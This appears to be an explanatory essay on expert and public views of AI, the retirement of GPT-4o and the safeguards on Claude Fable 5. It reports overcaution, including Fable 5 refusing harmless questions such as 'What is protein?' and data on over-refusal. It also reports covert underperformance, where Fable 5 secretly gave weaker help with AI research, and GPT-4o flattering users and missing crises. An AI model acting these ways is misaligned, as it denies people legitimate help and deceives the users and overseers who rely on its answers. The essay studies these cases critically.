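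Only 0.1 percent of the answers, or about four people, mentioned a lack of public involvement in decisions about AI. Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. If the danger lies mainly in how people use AI, it makes sense to involve the public only once systems are in use. Yet two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, so most do not blame users alone.

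### Where experts and the public differ

To compare researchers with the public, O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from a 2023 survey of UK adults by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They found that 87 percent of researchers and 57 percent of the public thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed its risks. The gap is wider among those who thought the benefits were greater. Tech Brew reports that 54 percent of researchers held this view, and Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril* puts the figure for the UK public at 13 percent.

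In the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) similarly compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The table shows the main results of both comparisons.

| View | Groups compared | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI match or outweigh the risks | Researchers worldwide, UK public | 87% | 57% |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | Researchers worldwide, UK public | 54% | 13% |
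| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Researchers worldwide, UK public | under 1% | 36% |
| Misinformation is a possible harm | Researchers worldwide, UK public | 77% | 68% |
| Use of personal data without consent is a possible harm | Researchers worldwide, UK public | 65% | 71% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | US experts, US public | 56% | 17% |
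| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | US experts, US public | 15% | 51% |
| The government will regulate AI too little | US experts, US public | 56% | 58% |

AI researchers and the public disagree mostly about benefits. In the UCL comparison, both groups picked the same top three harms: misinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers ranked less contact between people fourth, while the public chose worse customer service. Luye Bao and colleagues found something similar in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. About 41 percent of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21 percent of the public. People who know a great deal about AI therefore share the public's main worries, which makes it hard to argue that those worries come from ignorance.

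The agreement is limited evidence of shared views, because everyone chose harms from the same ready-made list. A researcher and a pensioner who both tick "cybercrime" may have quite different things in mind.

Experts may see more benefits in AI partly because they know more, since they will have heard of uses that most people have not. But people who think AI is promising are also more likely to make a career of it, and their income then depends on it. Scientific training alone does not seem to produce the optimism. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites a small 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. Among Pew's experts, men were more optimistic than women, though both had presented at AI conferences.

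Researchers and the public hardly differ on one current policy dispute, whether companies should need the creator's explicit permission before training a model on text or images. In the UCL survey, 47 percent of academics, 43 percent of researchers in industry and 37 percent of the UK public said they should. But a quarter of the public said they did not know, compared with 5 percent of researchers. Excluding those people, about half of the public and nearly half of the researchers want explicit permission. A company that blamed public anger over training data on confusion about how training works would have to explain why so many AI researchers agree with the public.

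### Researchers in companies

Researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were no more likely to say that people fail to understand the risks, so the sectors seem to disagree about what follows from the public's knowledge rather than about what the public knows. Company staff have a financial reason to think the worries are excessive, but they may also know of safeguards that outsiders have not seen, and people who share the public's worries may avoid such jobs. The survey cannot separate these explanations. However, company researchers named job losses and hype as their main worry slightly more often than academics did.

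This is the survey's closest approximation to AI developers, but it is a rough one. Someone in industry who publishes a paper on AI may work for a bank or a car maker. Even at a company that trains large models, a researcher who publishes may have no say in what the model refuses or how the company answers complaints. The survey also records opinions rather than decisions. A manager who privately thinks users are confused may still give them what they ask for because the users pay. Another may speak warmly of listening and change nothing. Judging how developers interpret disagreement therefore requires looking at what they did in particular disputes.

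### Does knowing more about AI make people like it more?

The belief that people who know more about AI want to use it more is also common outside research. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether this was true, and between 64 and 74 percent of each group said yes. They also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

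The forecasts were wrong, at least about willingness to use AI. In most of the seven studies, Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI with either a 25-question test they wrote themselves or a 17-question test written by Claude and ChatGPT. People with lower scores were typically keener to use AI. Undergraduates who knew less were more willing to use it for their assignments, and the same pattern appeared in a comparison of 27 countries. Tully and colleagues suggest that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works. Someone who watches a program predict which jokes people will find funny may feel awe if she assumes that this takes a sense of humour, but less awe if she knows that the program matches patterns in data.

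However, the results of Tully and colleagues partly support the deficit model. People who scored higher were less afraid of AI, as the deficit model predicts, and thought it more capable and more ethical. They were also keener to use it for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. The deficit model is mainly about whether people approve of a technology, which is different from whether they want to use a product. A student can have a chatbot write her essays while fearing what AI will do to humanity.

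*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a British survey of 1,465 people, in which 77 percent supported public funding for research in general but only 42 percent supported it when the research involved generative AI. People who knew more about science showed one of the largest drops in support. They may value careful research more and so have more to lose, in which case their disagreement is about values or the quality of AI's work.

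Other surveys support the deficit model. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* (2025) found that people who say they know more about AI trust it more and feel more comfortable with it, and recommended education. However, the strongest opponents of GM food thought they knew a lot, but tests showed they did not, so people's own ratings are a poor guide to their knowledge.

The best evidence on whether chatbot users view the technology differently comes from Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*. In December 2025 they asked 2,002 adults whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would do more harm or more good, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who used a chatbot at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than other people of the same age, gender, education and politics, while having a degree made practically no difference.

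A nineteen-point gap is large, but it is little evidence of what caused it. Using a chatbot may win people over, or people who dislike chatbots may avoid them. The sample was also unusual, because it came from an online panel in which 93 percent had tried a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in Britain according to another 2026 survey that Enock and Margetts cite. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*, Oman warns against a related mistake. A policymaker who reads that men and technically confident people are more comfortable with AI may conclude that everyone else needs training, without asking why they are uncomfortable. Oman and a colleague reviewed 320 pieces of evidence on public views and found that researchers who are positive about AI tend to report that the public is positive too, while critics report that the public is worried.

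King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) belongs on the critical side. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote it, also worked on the UCL survey. In June 2026, 42 percent of 2,055 UK adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, most often because of concerns about privacy and security. The share who saw more risks than benefits had risen from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent. The ONS had found only 28 percent in 2023, probably because many of its respondents said risks and benefits were equal, so levels from different surveys are not comparable. Members of Generation Z used AI more than older people did, but they saw more risks than benefits and were more likely to limit their use.

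Stilgoe concludes that companies are wrong to assume that the people most familiar with a technology will like it most. The generational figures do not fully support this, because young and old people differ in more than how often they use AI. Enock and Margetts found that, among people who used chatbots equally often, older people were slightly more positive, by 1.65 points per decade of age. The two surveys can therefore be reconciled, since young people can use AI more and trust it less as a group even if the regular users in each generation are the most enthusiastic.

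None of these researchers taught people about AI and then asked for their views again, as McPhetres and colleagues did with GM food. Their studies show who likes AI, but not whether a good course on the subject would change anyone's mind.

### Doubts about the people in charge

Some public doubts are about the people who build and regulate AI more than the technology. In a survey of 3,727 UK adults described by the Oxford Internet Institute, enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans think worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent. Teaching people how a language model works would not tell them whether its makers are careful.

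Both findings are correlations, and people may think less of AI's makers because they dislike AI, as seems to have happened with GM food. But Modhvadia's own survey of 3,513 UK adults, described in Communications of the ACM, also suggests that people can judge an application without knowing the technical details. Black and Asian respondents were more worried than others about facial recognition in policing, which Modhvadia connects to the disproportionate effect of such tools on them. Their worry seems to reflect knowledge of their own circumstances more than a lack of education.

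The public and many experts do have different expectations about jobs. The podcast host Wiblin, summarising an interview with a Pew director, reports that 56 percent of the US public but only 25 percent of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in the UK agree with that prediction. The deficit model would explain their concern as an exaggerated fear, but they agree with the head of a leading AI company, though his prediction may turn out to be wrong.

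## User complaints: the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days, then removed it again in February 2026 and did not bring it back. Users who objected gathered under the hashtag #keep4o, and some are still campaigning. OpenAI has publicly explained its decisions several times, and researchers have sorted and counted users' posts, so readers can compare what the company thought was behind the complaints with what users said.

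### Removal, restoration and retirement

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days after its release in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint that filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit, from people who had lost a way of working and from people who had lost something they talked about as a friend. One post, whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through depression, received 10,000 upvotes. By 10 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back and to show users which model was answering them. Only paying subscribers could choose the restored model.

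Some of the complaints about GPT-5 were correct. Early users reported mistakes in basic maths and logic. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*, Altman admitted that the router, the software that picks a model for each request, had failed for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than OpenAI intended.

In late September, users noticed that a different model was replying to emotional conversations even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said ChatGPT was now passing messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to models that OpenAI thought would handle them with more care, and that it would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had announced a similar change on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, but the example it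 gave was acute distress. The Decoder pointed out that Turley's wording covered much more. Subscribers could not turn the switching off, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides".

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It went ahead despite protests, which peaked around that date. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a vigil two weeks after the retirement, when thirty-odd people brought hundreds of paper cranes to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model. Other software can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will also end in January 2027.

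### How OpenAI explained the complaints

Altman gave the fullest explanation in a post a few days after the first removal, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. He wrote that some people were more strongly attached to particular AI models than people had been to earlier technologies. He said most users could tell reality from fiction, but a small percentage could not, and ChatGPT should not reinforce their delusions. He worried more about subtler cases, in which people think they feel better after a conversation but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being". He also said that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake, and he endorsed the principle "treat adult users like adults". Altman presented this as his current thinking rather than OpenAI's official position.

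The company's statements that month also treated reliance as a health problem. Three days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) conceded that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) then said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy" emotional reliance, among other improvements, but admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken during long conversations.

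By January 2026 OpenAI's emphasis had changed. In the retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy answers. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people and added that such changes "take time to adjust to". It did not give health as a reason for the retirement. When Fortune (2026) asked for comment, a spokesperson referred it to the same announcement.

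Altman's worry about people who wrongly think they feel better resembles the deficit model, with poor judgement or poor health in place of ignorance. It differs from the original form because OpenAI did not suggest that users would stop objecting once they understood how a language model works. But it still locates the problem in the user, and it gives the user's own account little weight, because someone GPT-4o was harming might also report that it helped. The explanation may still be true of many people. Researchers would have to follow users for months to find out, and the test results OpenAI published that autumn rated the models' replies, not how users fared.

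The remark about time to adjust is closer to what officials said about GM food when they recalled that people had once feared trains. It implies that the objection will fade by itself, so nobody needs to answer it.

Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* sympathised with a subscriber who had lost a carefully arranged workflow, but said of those grieving for a chatbot, "These people need help". Kellogg also records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon described getting many messages that begged for GPT-4o's return and that GPT-4o had "clearly" written. Another user replied that the scary part was that people had written them. Even if roon was right, a person who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint can still mean it.

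OpenAI's response suggests that it saw the complaints as more than a symptom. It restored GPT-4o, made its successors warmer and let users adjust their tone. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please subscribers, but it probably would not have made GPT-5.1 warmer if it had thought the wish for warmth was merely unhealthy. The idea that users need protection from their own preferences had the most influence when OpenAI switched emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen.

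### What users said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used it as a creative partner and called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. Many objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared the company to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child really wants.

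Lai also tested whether posts about losing choice were more likely than other posts to mention rights, consent or having a say. Lai used a risk ratio, which divides the share of posts about losing choice that used such language by the share of other posts that did. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Type of protest | Posts compared | Share of each | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
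| Rights | Any reference to lost choice, against none | 27.7% and 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28–2.68) |
| Rights | Explicit or coercive wording, against the rest | 30.6% and 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42–2.97) |
| Grief or betrayal | Explicit or coercive wording, against the rest | 15.3% and 13.6% | 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

Posts that complained about choice were therefore more likely to mention rights, but not clearly more likely to mention grief. The ratio of 2.05 is based on only 72 posts with explicit or coercive wording, 22 of which mentioned rights. Of the 31 that used words such as "forced", 16 (51.6 percent) mentioned rights. The other 41 mentioned rights no more often than posts that complained about choice in weaker terms or not at all.

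Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest, but the study shows only that two kinds of language tend to appear in the same posts. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is already close to writing about consent. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) goes further, citing the ratio of 1.85 as proof that users are twice as likely to join the resistance when a company violates their agency. But every post in the sample carried the campaign's hashtag, so the comparison cannot show why anyone joined.

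Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined, and a post could count towards two of them. About 40 percent of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes.

A third of the reasons (33.4 percent) concerned users' rights or broader public values. Many posts gave two reasons, so the share of posts is higher. Wu's totals imply that 10,558 of the 22,879 posts with a reason, or 46 percent, appealed to rights, public values or both. Trust and the relationship with the model was the largest single category, at 37 percent of posts with a reason, followed by the model's style and the quality of its answers, at 31 percent. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain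 itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent asked for access to GPT-4o. About 13 percent objected to portrayals of users as addicted, deluded or fake. Barely 1 percent wanted compensation or another specific remedy for their losses.

Neither sample represents GPT-4o's users as a whole. Both consist of people who chose to post under a campaign slogan, and some posted many times. The average was about four posts per account in Lai's data and ten in Wu's. The campaign assumes that OpenAI's 0.1 percent is a share of about 800 million users. If so, roughly 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and Wu's accounts equal less than 1 percent of them. The rest may have moved on without much regret, or may have been just as upset but said nothing on X.

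Wu's coding also needs more checking. So far one person has recoded the reasons given in 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that person's agreement with the majority of five AI models was 0.59 for rights and 0.73 for public values. Nobody has yet checked the coding of demands in the same way.

Some users may also have appealed to consumer rights in public to avoid being ridiculed for grieving over a chatbot, just as someone who merely dislikes GM food may prefer to talk about BSE. But relationships with the model topped Wu's list of reasons, so many users were willing to say what they missed.

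### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many users said that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They scripted 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as panic attacks, bereavement and a lonely retiree's growing dependence on a chatbot. They ran each script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the models were alike.

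| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |

The three models did not differ significantly in empathy. The newer ones were better at detecting a crisis but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a script about a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

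Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. If they are right, the protest rested partly on a factual error, and the deficit model would fit at least that part. But the test was poorly suited to detecting what users said they had lost. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for every model, so there was little room for one to score higher than another. All three models also had a standing instruction to "be warm", so the study could not show how warm each would have been without it. The study tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, whereas subscribers with GPT-4o were comparing it with the full GPT-5 and its successors. A ten-message script also cannot reproduce months of shared jokes and remembered details.

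No human rated the replies, and Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that automated judges can reward tone over substance. The first author founded the company that develops the scoring tool. Both authors disclose this and recommend that developers run psychological safety tests whenever they replace a model, which could bring the company business. That interest does not obviously favour either result on empathy, but it is a good reason to replicate the study with human raters.

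Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a difference the scores did not show because GPT-4o was less consistent and people remembered its best moments. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save it for its warmth. Keeman and Keeman reply that o4-mini was mainly a tool for developers, but it was also available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

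OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence on whether users were mistaken. The company acknowledged that subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and adjusted later models in response, so it did not treat the complaint as a misperception. Users could be right about the manner of the replies even if GPT-4o was no better at recognising distress. The study still gives them reason to doubt that the model they found most understanding was the safest to confide in.

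### The case for protecting users

OpenAI had serious grounds for concern about GPT-4o beyond the April 2025 update it withdrew for making the model flattering. Families began suing the company in August 2025, in some cases over suicides. Seven more suits followed in November, and 量子位 reports that the plaintiffs accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. These are allegations, but OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which makes them harder to dismiss.

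In October OpenAI released an updated GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped develop the update. According to Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises*, it gave 42 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* equates 0.07 percent with 560,000 people, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million. OpenAI decided what counted as an undesirable reply or a sign of attachment, but even if its estimate of attached users was much too high, the true number would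 still be large.

The same results weaken the health argument for the first removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a deliberately difficult test of emotional reliance. The original GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about half the time, and the October version did so about 97 percent of the time. The model that replaced GPT-4o in August therefore still had a serious problem with dependence, even if it was better than GPT-4o.

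It is also unclear how often chatbots cause a crisis and how often people already in crisis turn to them, as City AM's *ChatGPT* points out. The answer affects who is to blame, but a developer has some duty to vulnerable users either way. A model that misses signs of suicidal intent fails the person even if it had no part in causing the distress. The users' testimonials are also not entirely independent evidence, because a model that is very good at pleasing people may lead them to defend it. One researcher cited by Keeman and Keeman regards this as a safety problem in itself.

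Futurism's *Going on the Record* quotes Altman's frustration that critics called ChatGPT too restrictive and then too relaxed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the switching and the parental controls when OpenAI introduced them, while others said the company was treating adults like children.

The campaigners reply that GPT-4o did them good. The movement surveyed 604 people and reports that only 1 percent said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47 percent said their therapists approved. People who answer a campaign's survey are likely to support it, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general. The movement's archive of testimonials includes a claim that two weeks with GPT-4o cured irritable bowel syndrome. A developer shouldn't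 accept every such report, but it has no basis for assuming that someone who uses a chatbot to organise their thoughts is ill.

Their stronger argument is that OpenAI invited the attachment it later worried about. Altman marked GPT-4o's launch by posting the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. If a company encourages people to bond with a product, it has more responsibility for those who come to depend on it. That gives it a reason both to protect them and to withdraw the product gradually.

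The duty to vulnerable users is a better reason for switching sensitive conversations to other models than for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI was already doing this switching by January. It also kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers for six months after restoring it, and software developers can still use it. The reason OpenAI gave for the retirement was that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use. That is an ordinary business reason and does not depend on anything being wrong with the users.

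### Facts, values and trust

Some of the dispute is factual, including how many people still wanted GPT-4o. Free users could not select it, and subscribers had to switch back to it from the default. The 0.1 percent figure therefore shows that daily use was low across ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence of how many paying customers cared. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing the share among subscribers, but its announcement did not include that number. Whether long-term use of GPT-4o left people better or worse off is also a factual question, though a much harder one to answer.

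People who agreed on those facts would still disagree about values. Suppose that GPT-4o helped most of the people who chose it and badly harmed a few. Some would let adults take that risk and others would withdraw the model, and neither side need be confused. The climber in the earlier example could weigh the danger, whereas a person losing touch with reality may be unable to, which strengthens the case for intervening. But OpenAI cannot reliably tell that person from a novelist writing a sad scene. The more broadly it intervenes, from acute distress to any emotional topic, the more people it overrides to protect a few.

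OpenAI's handling of the changes increased users' distrust. Altman had promised in August to show users which model was answering, but in September they had to ask. The movement says that he had also promised plenty of notice before any future retirement, and that he said in October there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI then gave fifteen days' notice. Platformer, whose author's partner works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had argued in August for at least several months. In November roon, an OpenAI employee, wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The post wasn't company policy, but users who already felt mocked learned from it what at least one person at OpenAI thought.

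Nobody has measured whether any of OpenAI's explanations changed a user's mind. OpenAI met the main demand of August by bringing GPT-4o back that month, and posting fell from its first peak, though interest might have faded anyway. The warmer settings may have satisfied many people who never posted, but they did not satisfy the campaigners, who described GPT-5.1 as colder than GPT-4o.

The campaigners have since asked for less. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. Others could then run GPT-4o without OpenAI's safeguards, so a company worried about vulnerable users has good reason to refuse. Failing that, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model. According to 量子位, Anthropic had made such a promise in November 2025 for all its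 publicly released models, and it kept one of them, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users after retiring it. Storing GPT-4o's weights would cost OpenAI little and expose nobody to the model, but by October the company had not replied.

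## Refusal disputes: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made the model give deliberately weaker help with some kinds of AI research without telling the person asking, whereas GPT-4o's users could see that OpenAI had removed it. Researchers found out within hours, and Anthropic apologised the next day. Fable 5 also openly refused many harmless questions about biology and computer security, and complaints about those refusals took much longer to deal with.

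### How the safeguards worked

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers too good at exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI systems that check whether a request falls under a restricted topic. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the app notified the user of the switch. The API blocked flagged requests and gave developers a reason, unless they had arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over.

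The launch announcement listed three restricted topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. A fourth topic, "frontier LLM development", appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. It included work such as building the infrastructure used to train the most advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the limit would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

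### From the launch to the August loosening

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the protest came from open-source researchers who often criticise Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it. Anthropic gave way on 10 June and said flagged requests about AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces the apology, in which Anthropic called the hidden limits "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see the safeguards and the reasons for them.

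On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after a report of a gap in the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

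By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change on 7 August that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports further adjustments on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The new model still has safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026).

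### Harmless requests

The day after the launch, a journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" was downgraded to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Other users reported blocks on a debugging question and one about a little-known 2012 machine learning paper. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

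Some of these blocks were mistakes that a better classifier would fix, but many were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Fable 5 it made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. It later said that it had intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The protein question was harmless, so blocking it was a false positive, but the classifier was doing roughly what Anthropic had set it to do.

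For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, even when the scientist asking has honest aims, because Anthropic says good and bad uses can look the same. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

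A virologist at a vaccine company, like the hospice nurse asking about morphine, may have a legitimate request that someone intending harm could word identically. In that case, reading the request more carefully does not help, but checking who sent it might. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

The July tightening is an odder case because Anthropic itself was arguing that an authority had overestimated a danger. It maintained that the report behind the export controls involved only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could do the same things. It nevertheless trained the new classifier to block that behaviour, presumably because it wanted the controls lifted, and its users got more false positives as a result.

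### What a false-positive rate leaves out

Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 harmless requests and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them. It blocks 10,000 harmless requests, or 10,000 people if each sent one, however few real attacks there are. If 100 attackers also send one request each and the classifier catches 99, about one in a hundred of the 10,099 flagged requests is an attack. If there are only ten attackers and the classifier catches them all, the proportion is about one in a thousand.

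The rate also doesn't show that the errors are concentrated among particular people. A biologist using Fable 5 in June could expect a block on nearly everything, while a novelist might never see one. If errors were random, someone sending 50 harmless requests would have roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one block.

Anthropic's 0.03 percent figure measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it is wrong, as the blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. At that rate, the safeguard would act on 300 of every million requests, and those could all come from rival companies or all from students. The 85 percent reduction in biology fallbacks doesn't measure errors either, because it counts every fallback, justified or not.

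Researchers measure over-refusal directly by giving a model harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many it declines. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 such requests, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, which has 80,000 requests. AI models wrote them, and a panel of three AI models voted on which were harmless.

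A person or a model has to do that labelling, and their choices can settle the dispute before the test begins. Suppose there are 1,000 test requests, 100 of them from professional virologists, and a classifier flags all 100 plus 9 of the other 900. If the testers label the virology requests harmless, the false-positive rate is 109 in 1,000, or 10.9 percent. If they decide virology is too risky to count as harmless, they drop those requests from the set and the rate becomes 9 in 900, or 1 percent. The classifier is the same in both cases. The rate depends on whether the testers think a virologist's convenience is worth the risk, and a reader who sees only "1 percent" won't know they made that judgment.

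Fable 5's measured refusal rate varies widely with the test used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 0.49 percent of harmless prompts in the Claude app and 0.01 percent through the API. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected figures from outside testers.

| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
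| Traffic that the hidden safeguard would affect | about 0.03% | Anthropic's estimate |
| Harmless test prompts refused in the Claude app | 0.49% | Anthropic |
| Sessions in which a classifier triggered | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Tasks in a general index of AI ability that went to Opus 4.8 | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Attempts at a set of coding tasks that hit a safety refusal | 20.9% | Anthropic |
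| Long tasks refused in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | The test's evaluators |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | nearly 100% | Vals AI |

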